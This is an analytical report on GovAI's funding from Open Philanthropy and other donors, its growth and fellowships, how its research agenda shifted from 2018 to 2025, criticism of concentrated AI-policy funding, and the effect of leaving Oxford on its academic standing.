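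In his introduction to GovAI's 2025 report, Garfinkel writes that 74 people took part in that year's Seasonal Fellowship, but the chapter on training gives the number as 81. The higher number fits the rest of the report better. GovAI describes it as a 125% increase on 2024, which is correct for a 2024 total of 36 fellows, and calls its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 an increase of nearly 25%. The 74 may leave out people who dropped out or took part on different terms, but GovAI doesn't explain the difference.

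Either number is well above the 60 or so that GovAI had planned. It ran three groups instead of two, including its first in Washington, DC, which started in October. About 18,000 people applied, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and GovAI accepted roughly one in 220.

GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. This is encouraging for a donor who wants more people in the field, but GovAI has so many applicants that it could choose people who might have found such jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

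GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025. It wanted to be closer to policymakers and other nonprofits and to recruit from a larger pool. It accepted that the move would disrupt its staff. In early 2026 it was setting up a Washington office for its American fellows and researchers. It now also has some staff in San Francisco.

### The grants of 2025

Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI grew about as fast as GovAI's spending. The funder awarded $7.2 million in 2025, up from $3.5 million in 2024, and made all of the 2025 awards in the first half of the year.

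The largest entry is $2,995,207 in general support from February. The grant text in Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* describes two grants but doesn't give the amount of each. Another $2.8 million in general support followed in June. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, the notice of that grant, mentions a grant in May without giving the amount. The figure for May is $1 million, but it is less well documented than the others.

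Another Open Philanthropy grant, $441,613 for building the field of AI governance, is harder to date. Open Philanthropy put "February 2025" in the title but described the grant as following support from December 2021, according to the description reproduced by Longterm Wiki. It had made at least six other grants to GovAI between those dates. Open Philanthropy may have meant its last grant for field-building, which was also the purpose of the December 2021 award, or it may have reused an old description.

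February 2025 is the better date, because Open Philanthropy used it in the grant's title. The $441,613 grant seems to be separate from the two general support grants, since it has its own entry and a different purpose. If it were one of those two, the total for 2025 would fall to $6.8 million.

Jaan Tallinn promised GovAI up to $756,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, after GovAI had received nothing in the 2024 round. Only $60,000 was unconditional. The other $696,000 was a matching pledge, which the fund says it distributes only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Longterm Wiki lists the grant as $756,000 and gives the condition in a note, so the headline figure is a maximum, as it was for the 2018 award to FHI.

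SFF's note doesn't give the matching ratio or define outside funds. If a grant from Open Philanthropy counted, GovAI could have met the condition without finding a new donor.

### Every award to GovAI since 2020

The table lists every public grant that Open Philanthropy made to GovAI by name. It leaves out the money for Dafoe's research at Yale and Oxford and the awards to FHI.

| Date | Amount | Term | Route | Purpose |
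|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | Not stated | BERI | General support |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Two years | Centre for Effective Altruism | Building the field |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | Not stated | Effective Ventures* | Workshop for experts on computing power |
| September 2022 | $19,200 | Not stated | Effective Ventures* | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | Not stated | Effective Ventures* | General support |
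| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | Not stated | Unclear | General support |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | Two years | Unclear | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | Three years | Unclear | General support |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | Not stated | GovAI* | General support (two grants) |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | Not stated | GovAI* | Building the field |
| May 2025 | $1,000,000 | Not stated | GovAI* | General support |
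| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | Not stated | GovAI* | General support |
| **Total** | **$16,794,152** | | | |

An asterisk marks a route inferred from which organization could legally accept money for GovAI at the time. The three grants from late 2024 came while GovAI was separating from its sponsor or just afterwards, so either organization might have received them. The May 2023 grant includes $1.5 million added later.

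General support makes up 82% of the total. Open Philanthropy gave $10.7 million, or 64% of the total, in the nine months from October 2024 to June 2025.

### How much of the money comes from one donor

Open Philanthropy's 2025 awards equal 61% of GovAI's 2025 spending. This percentage is not a reliable measure of Open Philanthropy's share, because it depends heavily on when the donor approves its grants. A donor can award money in one year for GovAI to spend in the next two or three.

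In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded GovAI only about $70,000. The same method would make it a minor donor that year, even though GovAI was spending largely from the $2.5 million it had received in December 2021. For 2024, the method puts Open Philanthropy's share at 58% if the later addition to the May 2023 grant counts towards 2023, and at 82% if it counts towards 2024.

A longer period gives a better estimate. October 2024 is a convenient starting point, because by then GovAI had probably spent most of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. If it spent its 2024 budget evenly over the year, its spending from October 2024 to December 2025 was:

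$1.5 million + $11.9 million = $13.4 million

Open Philanthropy awarded $10.7 million in that period, but some of it was for later. The two grants from November 2024 run until late 2026 and late 2027, so about $0.55 million of them was for the time after 2025. If GovAI had spent everything else by the end of 2025, Open Philanthropy's share would be:

($10.7 million − $0.55 million) ÷ $13.4 million ≈ 76%

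The large uncertainty is the June 2025 grant, which has no stated term. If GovAI saved all $2.8 million of it for 2026, the share would be:

($10.7 million − $0.55 million − $2.8 million) ÷ $13.4 million ≈ 55%

The best estimate is therefore about 55% to 75%. If GovAI spent half of the June grant in 2025, the share is about two thirds, the same as the estimate for 2022 to September 2024. Starting the calculation in January 2022 instead, with the earlier guess of $4 million for spending in 2022 and 2023, gives 59% to 72%.

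Any unannounced grants from Open Philanthropy would raise the share. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an EA Forum post, bases its figures for Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, on public grants, and its author didn't know the total of the unannounced ones. An unannounced grant of $1 million, spent within the fifteen months, would add about seven percentage points. The share would also be higher if GovAI still had unspent Open Philanthropy money in October 2024. But a careful director would keep several months' spending in reserve, and any grant money in that reserve would lower the share.

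Official documents may not settle the question. GovAI has completed its first audit, of its 2024 accounts, but its annual reports don't list how much each donor gave. American charities' tax returns show their total income, but charities like GovAI don't normally have to disclose their donors' names publicly. The UK subsidiary's first accounts cover only one part of GovAI. They run to 31 December 2025 and were due at Companies House, the UK company register, by 7 May 2026.

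### What is public about 2026

No 2026 award from Coefficient Giving to GovAI is public. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant database has twelve entries for GovAI, the same number as the table above, and one of them was last updated in March (Longterm Wiki, 2026).

GovAI spent about $1 million a month in 2025. On the assumptions above, it had between $0.55 million and $3.35 million of Open Philanthropy's published grants left at the end of the year, enough for about three months at most at that rate.

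But GovAI kept growing. It planned to expand its research team by 25% to 50% in 2026 and to support 18 to 20 Research Scholars, up from 15. It now reports more than 100 fellows a year and has opened the Washington office. If its spending grew by 25%, it would need nearly $15 million in 2026, or somewhat less without the London fit-out costs.

GovAI must have had other money to pay for this. Coefficient Giving is the most likely source, since GovAI thanked it for "commitments and donations" in 2025 and a commitment can cover later years. Coefficient Giving may also publish some awards long after it makes them, or not at all. Other donors could have increased their support too, but they would have had to give far more to pay for most of a year.

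The only public grant from 2026 is again from Tallinn, who promised $552,000 through SFF plus up to $274,000 in matching money, for a maximum of $826,000. The maximum is only 9% higher than in 2025, but the unconditional part rose from $60,000 to $552,000, so GovAI can plan around much more of the money.

Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures also joined SFF's 2026 round, contributing to more than half of the listed grants but not to GovAI's. Before that round, SFF grants reliably came from other funders. From 2026, anyone measuring GovAI's dependence on Moskovitz will need to check who funded each SFF grant.

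### Whether GovAI found a wider range of donors

GovAI doesn't seem to have hired the professional fundraiser it had planned for 2025. Its report for that year doesn't repeat the plan or name anyone new in that job, though it may not list all the new operations staff. GovAI did set up a separate email address for potential donors. It also sought people with fundraising experience for a new part of its 2026 summer fellowship, but as fellows rather than as its own fundraisers.

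The list of named donors didn't get longer either. For 2025, GovAI thanked Coefficient Giving, SFF, Longview Philanthropy and many people who gave through the donation websites Giving What We Can and Every.org. The list doesn't include the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV or the anonymous donors from 2024, but they may still have contributed, since GovAI doesn't claim to name everyone. The small donors diversify GovAI's funding, but it hasn't said how much they gave, and it would take 1,000 people giving $1,000 each to match one month's spending.

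The named institutions are not entirely separate from each other either. Tallinn also gave Longview $1.2 million in general support in 2024.

GovAI seems to have raised much more in total from donors other than Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy paid for 55% to 76% of GovAI's spending between October 2024 and December 2025, others paid for $3.2 million to $6.0 million. That is $2.6 million to $4.8 million a year, compared with a little over $1 million a year in the earlier period. SFF's grants can account for only a small part of that total, so donors whose amounts are unpublished must have given at least $2.5 million, during those months or earlier.

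GovAI raised more money from other sources, but Open Philanthropy increased its grants about as quickly, so Open Philanthropy's share of the funding probably changed little. GovAI had announced that it would diversify its funding in 2025, but any diversification by the end of that year was too small to detect in the public figures.

The amount GovAI would have to replace if it lost its largest donor grew. Two thirds of GovAI's spending was about $4 million in 2024 and $7.9 million in 2025. Tallinn's entire 2026 pledge would replace about a tenth of the 2025 figure. GovAI could cut some costs quickly by taking fewer fellows and Research Scholars, but it would still have to pay rent in London and Washington.

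## How the research agenda changed, and whether donors shaped it

GovAI's largest donor has probably paid for around two thirds of its work since 2022, so it could have strongly influenced what GovAI's staff studied. Their subjects changed a great deal. In 2021 they were writing about nuclear diplomacy in the 1940s, and in 2025 they were estimating how much AI might increase the risk of a biological attack. But AI, the needs of governments and GovAI's leadership also changed in those years, and any of these might explain the shift without the donor's influence.

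### The agenda in 2018 and 2021

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) sets out the Oxford program's research agenda, which Dafoe had first drafted in July 2017. It divides the field into three parts. Nineteen pages cover the technical landscape, meaning what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how to make it safe. Fourteen cover AI politics, from inequality to arms races. Only four cover ideal governance, meaning the institutions people would want if they could design them from scratch.

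Dafoe concentrated on catastrophes and described four: permanent dictatorship, war between great powers, AI systems that don't share human values, and competition that gradually makes everyone give up what they care about. His agenda also covered job losses, public opinion, regulation and ways to verify international agreements, so GovAI's later research on jobs and regulation was more a change of emphasis than a departure from it.

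He soon added policy as a fourth part. In slides from a 2019 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he described it as the "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions". GovAI stayed at Oxford for another two years.

For 2021, GovAI listed 24 publications that its team had led or contributed to. Garfinkel and his colleagues sorted them by field, and their author lists show how many Dafoe worked on:

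| Field | Publications | With Dafoe as an author |
|---|---|---|
| Political science and international relations | 7 | 5 |
| Law and policy | 6 | 3 |
| Economics of AI | 4 | 0 |
| Surveys | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 2 | 2 |
| Computer science and other technologies | 2 | 0 |
| History | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **13** |

The history paper was about the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when people fear a technology enough, but that this support can be weak and cynical.

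In one of the surveys, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers about the ethics and governance of AI. The economics papers included work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how AI might affect developing countries. Some of the political science papers had no obvious connection to AI. One was about how a country's reputation for standing firm affects its crises with rivals. A donor worried about AI is unlikely to have asked for that, though other institutions may have paid for some of this work, since many of the authors had jobs elsewhere.

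### The agenda in 2024 and 2025

By 2024 GovAI had three core research areas: computing power, risk management at AI companies, and regulation of "frontier" models, the most capable ones available. These subjects were much closer to decisions officials and companies were making at the time.

Much of the risk management research was about safety frameworks, in which a company sets out the risks it considers unacceptable and how it will avoid them. GovAI's researchers designed a rubric for grading these frameworks, and GovAI gave some companies feedback on theirs. The researchers also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A company might argue that its model isn't good enough at hacking to make cyberattacks much more likely.

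In 2025 GovAI set up separate teams for risk management and threat modeling, which means working out how somebody might use AI to cause harm and how likely they are to succeed. Luca Righetti estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The specialists and forecasters who reviewed his report gave similar middle estimates, but all of them were very uncertain.

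GovAI also did more research on American policy and the economy. Its researchers found that building a large data center cost about the same overall in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Others estimated that the average American company could use language models directly for 17% of its employees' tasks, or 47% if it partly built them into other software. For 2026, GovAI planned to expand into subjects such as military uses of AI and how AI could speed up innovation.

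The tone also changed. Dafoe had focused on extreme dangers, but Garfinkel began his review of 2025 by asking how decision-makers could get valuable AI systems developed quickly and adopted widely, and then asked how they could protect the public.

### What the grant texts show

A donor can influence research most directly by earmarking a grant for a subject. It can also refuse to renew a grant if it dislikes the results, or fund people who already want to do the work it values. A director who depends on a donor may also try to guess what the donor wants before it says anything.

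Earmarks explain very little of what GovAI did. Apart from the two field-building grants, Open Philanthropy's only published grants to GovAI for a narrow purpose were $50,532 for a workshop and $19,200 for a research assistant. Together they make up 0.4% of the total, and Open Philanthropy didn't name a research subject in its notice of the assistant grant.

The wording of the larger grants also stayed much the same while the research changed. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy wrote that GovAI would do AI governance research and "develop a talent pipeline" for people entering the field. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023), its *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) and its notice for June 2025 use very similar wording. Longterm Wiki reproduces a slightly different phrase, about building the research community, for the two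 general support grants of February 2025. A reader could not tell from any of these texts whether GovAI was studying the Baruch Plan or bioterrorism.

Most of these grant notices do mention training, which the 2020 notice did not. So if the donor steered anything, it may have been the balance between research and training. GovAI went from five fellows in 2019 to about 80 in 2025, when its research team had 17 people. But it had started the fellowship before the first of these grants, and the notices describe how GovAI intended to use the money, so they could simply reflect Garfinkel's plans.

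A notice is also only a public summary, and the donor and recipient may have agreed on much more. Open Philanthropy mentioned in the 2020 notice that GovAI's staff had reviewed the page before publication. This helps avoid mistakes, but neither side would likely use such a page to reveal that the donor had asked for a different project.

### Renewal, selection and anticipation

The influence of a threat of non-renewal is harder to test, because the threat may not be visible unless the donor carries it out. Open Philanthropy kept renewing its support, usually with larger sums. That could mean Open Philanthropy was happy to let GovAI choose its subjects, or that GovAI kept choosing subjects Open Philanthropy liked. Longer grants reduce the pressure, but the three-year, $600,000 grant Open Philanthropy awarded in November 2024 would cover less than three weeks of GovAI's spending at its 2025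 rate.

The economic research is slight evidence that donors didn't closely control GovAI's agenda. Open Philanthropy supported GovAI as part of its program on potential risks from advanced AI, and the cost of data centers in the Emirates is only loosely related to those risks. Labor economics is more closely related, since Dafoe had listed job losses among AI's risks in 2018, but it isn't an obvious priority for a donor worried about catastrophes. General support let GovAI study both subjects without asking for a new grant.

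There is better evidence that Open Philanthropy chose a group whose interests it already shared. It was funding Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI before GovAI had its present name. If a donor picks researchers who think extreme risks are important, they will study extreme risks without being told to. The money then has a large effect on how many people with those beliefs can do research full-time, but little on what each researcher believes.

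Dafoe came close to describing anticipation in his 2018 agenda. He explained that he focused on extreme risks, rather than moderate or small ones, because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritized them, including many effective altruists. He gave reasons unrelated to his audience for writing more about risks than opportunities, such as that risks often need attention sooner and that markets are often less likely to deal with them.

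The donor's staff were also involved in the agenda more directly. Dafoe singled out thirteen people for their help, including Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and thanked Jaan Tallinn in a longer list. He took his description of how much AI might transform the world from a 2016 blog post Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy.

None of this shows that Dafoe changed his mind to please a donor. The field was so small that the people funding the research were also among those best able to comment on it, and it would have been odd to leave them out. But researchers and funders were exchanging ideas long before GovAI had to write most of its grant applications. They had another opportunity to do so later, when Ajeya Cotra sat on GovAI's advisory board while working at Open Philanthropy.

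Coefficient Giving also tells applicants what work it wants to fund. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, invited projects to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and named areas such as law, international coordination and technical AI governance. Researchers who wanted to study other topics, such as copyright, would probably apply elsewhere. Grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years.

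The idea of technical AI governance may have passed from GovAI to its donor. In 2024 GovAI's researchers published a paper that introduced the term and listed open problems in the field. In May 2025, through a call for proposals, Good Ventures awarded $56,915 for a workshop on the same subject (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Governance Workshop*, 2025). The donor's staff may have known about the work before the paper came out, or encouraged it. But a funder that reads its recipients' research will pick up some of their priorities, so similar interests alone are not evidence of who had them first.

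### The compute workshop

The clearest case of a donor funding a particular subject is Open Philanthropy's $50,532 grant of September 2022. The grant was for a meeting where experts in chip design, the infrastructure for large AI models, and governance would discuss ideas in compute governance, which means using access to computing power to influence how people develop AI. Open Philanthropy specified that these should be ideas that could reduce existential risk.

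Two years later, compute was one of GovAI's core research areas. Its staff helped write a report, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which explains why governments might find compute easier to control than data or algorithms. Advanced chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and very few companies can make them. The researchers also warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

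The donor's $50,000 was far too little to buy a research program, since it might have paid one researcher for about six months. General support must have paid for much more of the compute research. The workshop could still have mattered by introducing people to each other or showing which proposals were technically possible, but Open Philanthropy doesn't say whether it or GovAI suggested the meeting.

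GovAI had other reasons to study compute. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month after the grant, and officials needed advice on how such controls might work. In Britain, GovAI submitted a joint response to the government's Future of Compute Review with OpenAI and two other research groups, according to one of those groups, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

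### Policymakers, staff and the move from Oxford

In June 2021, GovAI explained its turn towards policy by saying that the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some of its staff were interested in more practical work. It didn't mention donors, but it had been asked only whether Dafoe's job at DeepMind would affect its research on regulation.

Demand from policymakers grew. The European Union passed its AI Act, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting of a code of practice for companies that had to comply with the Act. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which GovAI's researchers could then assess. For 2026, GovAI planned to study how companies could comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. Nobody could have done this research in 2018, regardless of who funded it, because these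 laws and frameworks did not yet exist.

But Dafoe had already written in 2018 that government and company leaders were asking for guidance, and the program still produced mostly foundational research for several more years. Demand alone therefore doesn't explain the timing of the change. Officials in 2018 may have wanted general briefings, whereas in 2024 they had specific rules to write.

The demand isn't entirely independent of GovAI's funding either. Jade Leung, one of its project managers in 2018, became the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Other former fellows and scholars work at the institute, the EU's AI Office and several AI companies. Donors paid GovAI to train people for the field, and some of those people now work for the institutions that ask GovAI for advice. The institutions would presumably have needed advice from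 someone, but these people's time at GovAI makes them more likely to think of it and to share its view of which questions matter.

Staff changes explain more of the shift in agenda than GovAI's short answer suggests. Dafoe was an author of 13 of the 24 publications in 2021, including most of the political science and the Baruch Plan study. When he left to work full-time at DeepMind, GovAI lost the person most responsible for that work.

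His successor, Garfinkel, has a doctorate in international relations and has studied the causes of war, so one wouldn't expect less political science from the change of director alone. Anderljung's rise fits the new agenda better. He worked on secondment at the Cabinet Office, a British government department, before becoming GovAI's head of policy, and in 2024 GovAI put him in charge of both policy and research. He was a named author of at least five of the six publications GovAI highlighted that year.

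Leaving Oxford probably also helped GovAI shift toward policy work. Garfinkel wrote in the 2021 report that GovAI planned to expand this work "as a result" of its new flexibility. This is the most direct statement by anyone at GovAI about why its work was changing. Dafoe's 2019 slides show that the shift began before the move, but leaving made it easier to hire for policy jobs that would have seemed out of place in a philosophy faculty.

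GovAI opened its London and Washington offices later, mostly because its agenda had changed. It decided to do more for American policymakers before it ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025. Staff in Washington were then likely to find more American questions to study.

Most likely, GovAI's researchers and managers changed the agenda in response to the outside world, and Open Philanthropy's money let them do so on a much larger scale. Open Philanthropy's preferences probably mattered most at the beginning, when it decided that Dafoe's kind of research was worth funding.

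### A paper that attracted money

Research can also attract a donor to a subject. In 2020 Dafoe and several co-authors published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, about how AI systems might learn to cooperate with each other and with people. In a shorter article in *Nature* in 2021, they argued that scientists should stop treating intelligence as something a machine has on its own and make AI more social.

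According to Garfinkel, the paper led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation started with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, nearly as much as the $16.8 million in published grants that Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest donor, made to GovAI by name over five years.

Garfinkel had good reason to credit his colleagues, and the donor may already have been interested in cooperation. A paper can give a donor a plan for money it already hoped to spend. Even so, the researchers published their ideas before the donor committed the money, whereas the usual worry is that funding comes first and shapes the research.

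The case also weakens the idea that GovAI chose its research subjects mainly for their funding prospects. The $15 million went to a separate foundation, and GovAI didn't list cooperative AI among its research areas for 2024 or 2025, though a subject that attracted so much money would have been a good one to keep. Dafoe's departure is a simpler explanation for why GovAI didn't keep it.

### Criticism of concentrated funding in AI policy

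The best-known criticism of Open Philanthropy's role in AI policy is about the fellows it funded in Washington. In October 2023, the journalist Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

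Open Philanthropy had also given $15.5 million that year to RAND, a large policy research organization, for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had received $97 million in two grants and got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy.

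The critics Bordelon quoted thought this money would distort policy even if every researcher was honest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would concentrate on speculative dangers and neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, added that Congress has a short attention span and may pass only one major law on AI. If so, a well-funded group could influence that law just by getting its subject discussed first, without persuading everyone.

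They also complained that the influence was hard to see. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) called it covert. That seems too strong, because Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants. But a busy senator is unlikely to search a grants database before listening to an adviser.

Critics still object to how the money is distributed. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the civil society group AlgorithmWatch says that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future, receive "outsized resources". The group doesn't dismiss long-term risks, but it argues that these schools of thought are weak on AI's social and political effects and attract powerful supporters because their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

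Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that the organization funded many people who didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon and had once been a doctoral scholar at GovAI, said Horizon didn't select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or assign them to particular offices. RAND said its rules stopped any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its research.

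These replies are persuasive against the claim that Open Philanthropy dictates conclusions, but less persuasive against the complaint about selection. Both RAND grants were for Matheny to spend as he thought best, but the critics objected to a donor giving so much discretion to people who already agreed with it. General support protects well against interference, but it does nothing to stop a donor from choosing grantees who share its views.

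One document supports Horizon's critics, though ambiguously. In 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests" in catastrophic risks and technology's long-term effects. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

The two sides also disagreed about who would benefit from the policies. Raji thought that licenses for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could afford to comply. Levine replied that the rules would apply only to the most powerful models, so their costs would fall on those same companies. Which of them is right depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. A company rich enough to train a frontier model can probably afford to comply, but a high threshold would at least exempt smaller companies.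 The industry was also divided over licensing, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supported and Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed.

### What applies to GovAI

Most of this criticism is about Horizon, RAND and CSET. When British critics brought up GovAI in 2023, they focused on its links to AI companies, especially the fact that Dafoe chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind. GovAI staff and employees of several AI companies had also written a paper together on ways to regulate frontier models, including licensing.

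GovAI shares some features with the organizations in Bordelon's report. It relies on the same main donor, and it sends staff on secondment to the British government and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. GovAI hasn't said who pays them while they are there. In 2026 it also planned a part-time course for congressional and executive staff in the United States. But its fellows mostly spend their three months at GovAI's offices, doing research on projects they choose.

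The argument about neglected subjects fits GovAI fairly well. Copyright, privacy and biased algorithms aren't among its main research areas for 2024 or 2025, although it does study jobs as well as catastrophes. A small organization has to specialize, but these gaps become a problem if officials treat GovAI as a source of general advice on AI policy.

GovAI's conflict-of-interest policy ruled out money from AI companies, but there is a less obvious potential conflict. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. He told Politico that any profits would go to his philanthropic work. This removes his personal financial motive, but it also means that his philanthropy will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. GovAI advises leading AI companies on their safety policies and governments on how to regulate those companies. There is no sign that the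 investment has affected this advice.

### Evidence that could settle the question

GovAI's grant applications would be much more useful than the public notices for judging whether donors steered its research. If the proposals changed after comments from the donor's staff, and the research changed with them, that would be good evidence of steering. If GovAI usually sent a finished plan and the donor decided only how much of it to fund, steering would seem much less likely. Open Philanthropy's internal reasons for each renewal would also help, especially for any request that it cut or refused.

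Applications don't show the projects that GovAI never proposed. Former researchers might know of some, and they have less reason than current staff to be tactful. An interviewer could ask them whether anyone dropped a good idea because they thought Open Philanthropy would dislike it. A few specific examples, with dates, would be better evidence than a general feeling that researchers always had the donor in mind.

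Comparing GovAI with other research groups might be the fairest test of donor influence. If university centers with public funding also moved from international relations towards frontier regulation and safety frameworks between 2021 and 2025, then events in the world probably drove most of the change at GovAI. If only the groups funded by Open Philanthropy moved that way, donor influence would be a much more likely explanation. The comparison would have to allow for the donor's original choice of whom to fund, because groups that worry about extreme risks might respond differently to the same events.

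## What leaving Oxford did to academic standing

When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, it gave up direct access to doctorates and professorships, which a charity can't grant. It is hard to measure how much this damaged its standing among academics, partly because its director, research topics and audience changed at about the same time.

### What the university had supplied

Oxford gave GovAI's senior staff academic posts and titles. Oxford's appointment panels included outsiders, which could slow hiring but also gave people with no stake in the team's success a say in whom it employed.

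Doctoral study is the clearest example of something only a university could provide. A donor could pay students' fees and living costs, but the university had to admit them, examine their theses and award the degrees. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $939,263 for new DPhil (Oxford's PhD) positions at FHI. It revised the amount that October and didn't say how many students the money was for.

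FHI had offered scholarships like these since 2018. According to Sandberg, the scholars came from nearly every academic division of the university and studied subjects such as law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. The scholarships gave FHI some of the breadth it couldn't get through senior appointments.

Oxford's name probably helped with officials too, though nobody can say how much. Sandberg lists eight people the UK Parliament invited to present their work, including Dafoe, who also spoke to a European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence. These people were experts on their subjects, so they might have received some of the same invitations if they had worked at a think tank.

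The number of applicants for GovAI's fellowships has soared since it left Oxford, although Asya Bergal worried in 2021 that it would attract fewer talented people without the university's prestige. GovAI clearly didn't need the Oxford name to fill its fellowships, but interest in AI grew enormously in those years, so the name might still have brought in more applicants, or stronger ones.

### What GovAI published in 2021 and 2025

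GovAI's output lists for 2021 and 2025 allow a rough comparison. The 2021 list is a reasonable baseline for the Oxford years because Garfinkel dated only four of its 24 publications after the October relaunch.

The table counts each item in the main list once, by the venue GovAI gave. If GovAI gave no venue, the table uses the link's destination instead. A preprint is a paper posted online before or without peer review. An article that GovAI labeled a comment in *Nature* counts as opinion.

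| Type of publication | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 7 | None named |
| Conference proceedings | 4 | None named |
| Preprints and working papers | 6 | 5 |
| GovAI reports, and papers on its website with no venue given | 3 | 22 |
| Reports from other organizations | 3 | 1 |
| Opinion | 1 | 0 |
| **Total in the main list** | **24** | **28** |
| Short essays and opinion articles in a separate list | 3 | 8 |

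In 2021, 11 of the 24 publications, or 46%, were in journals or conference proceedings. The 2025 share is unknown because GovAI didn't give a venue for any of that year's 28 publications. Some of the 22 papers on its website may also have appeared in journals. If the share had stayed the same, about 13 of the 28 would have been in journals or proceedings. Finding the actual number would require looking up every title, then checking again in a year or two, since some papers may still have been under review when GovAI compiled the list.

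In 2021 GovAI said where every paper had appeared. In 2025 it named the venue only for three of the shorter pieces, which had appeared in *Noema*, in *The Republic Journal*, and with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. GovAI apparently expected readers of its 2025 report to care less about journals. The list of outputs in its 2024 report also has a section for policy advice, which the 2021 list did not.

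Even if GovAI did publish fewer journal articles, leaving Oxford might have had little to do with it. Dafoe co-wrote six of the 11 papers in journals and proceedings in 2021, and the economist Anton Korinek co-wrote another two. GovAI would probably have published fewer such papers after Dafoe went to DeepMind, even if it had stayed at Oxford.

The change of subject matters too. In 2021 GovAI's researchers wrote a lot about international relations, which has established journals and questions that stay relevant for years. A paper on whether AI companies should relax their safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model is most useful while companies are still writing their rules for that situation, and peer review can easily take longer than that.

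Journal articles are also a poor measure of useful research. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, when it had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Sandberg thinks its staff may have done a fair amount of this work mainly to satisfy grants.

### Other signs of recognition

GovAI now calls itself a think tank that helps decision-makers in government and industry, whereas in 2021 Garfinkel described its mission as "building a global research community". GovAI still advertises its academic record, saying its researchers have published in leading peer-reviewed venues, including *Science*, the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

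GovAI doesn't date these papers, and its 2021 list already had one in *Science* and one at NeurIPS, so part of the claim could rest on work from the Oxford years. But GovAI also named *Science* and FAccT among its venues for 2024, along with ICML, another machine learning conference. Its researchers were still publishing in selective venues three years after leaving the university.

The guests at GovAI's events changed more noticeably. In 2021 its seminar speakers included the economists David Autor and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang. In November 2025 GovAI held an event in London to mark two years since the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The speakers were the British minister for AI, the prime minister's AI adviser, a Google DeepMind scientist and a Stanford researcher. GovAI still seems able to attract well-known people,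 but more of them now work in government or at AI companies.

Academics also play a large part in running GovAI. Three of its five directors (Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ord) hold university posts, and Toner is interim head of a research center at Georgetown. They can help GovAI choose good managers and sensible priorities, but a board doesn't check research papers the way a journal's reviewers do.

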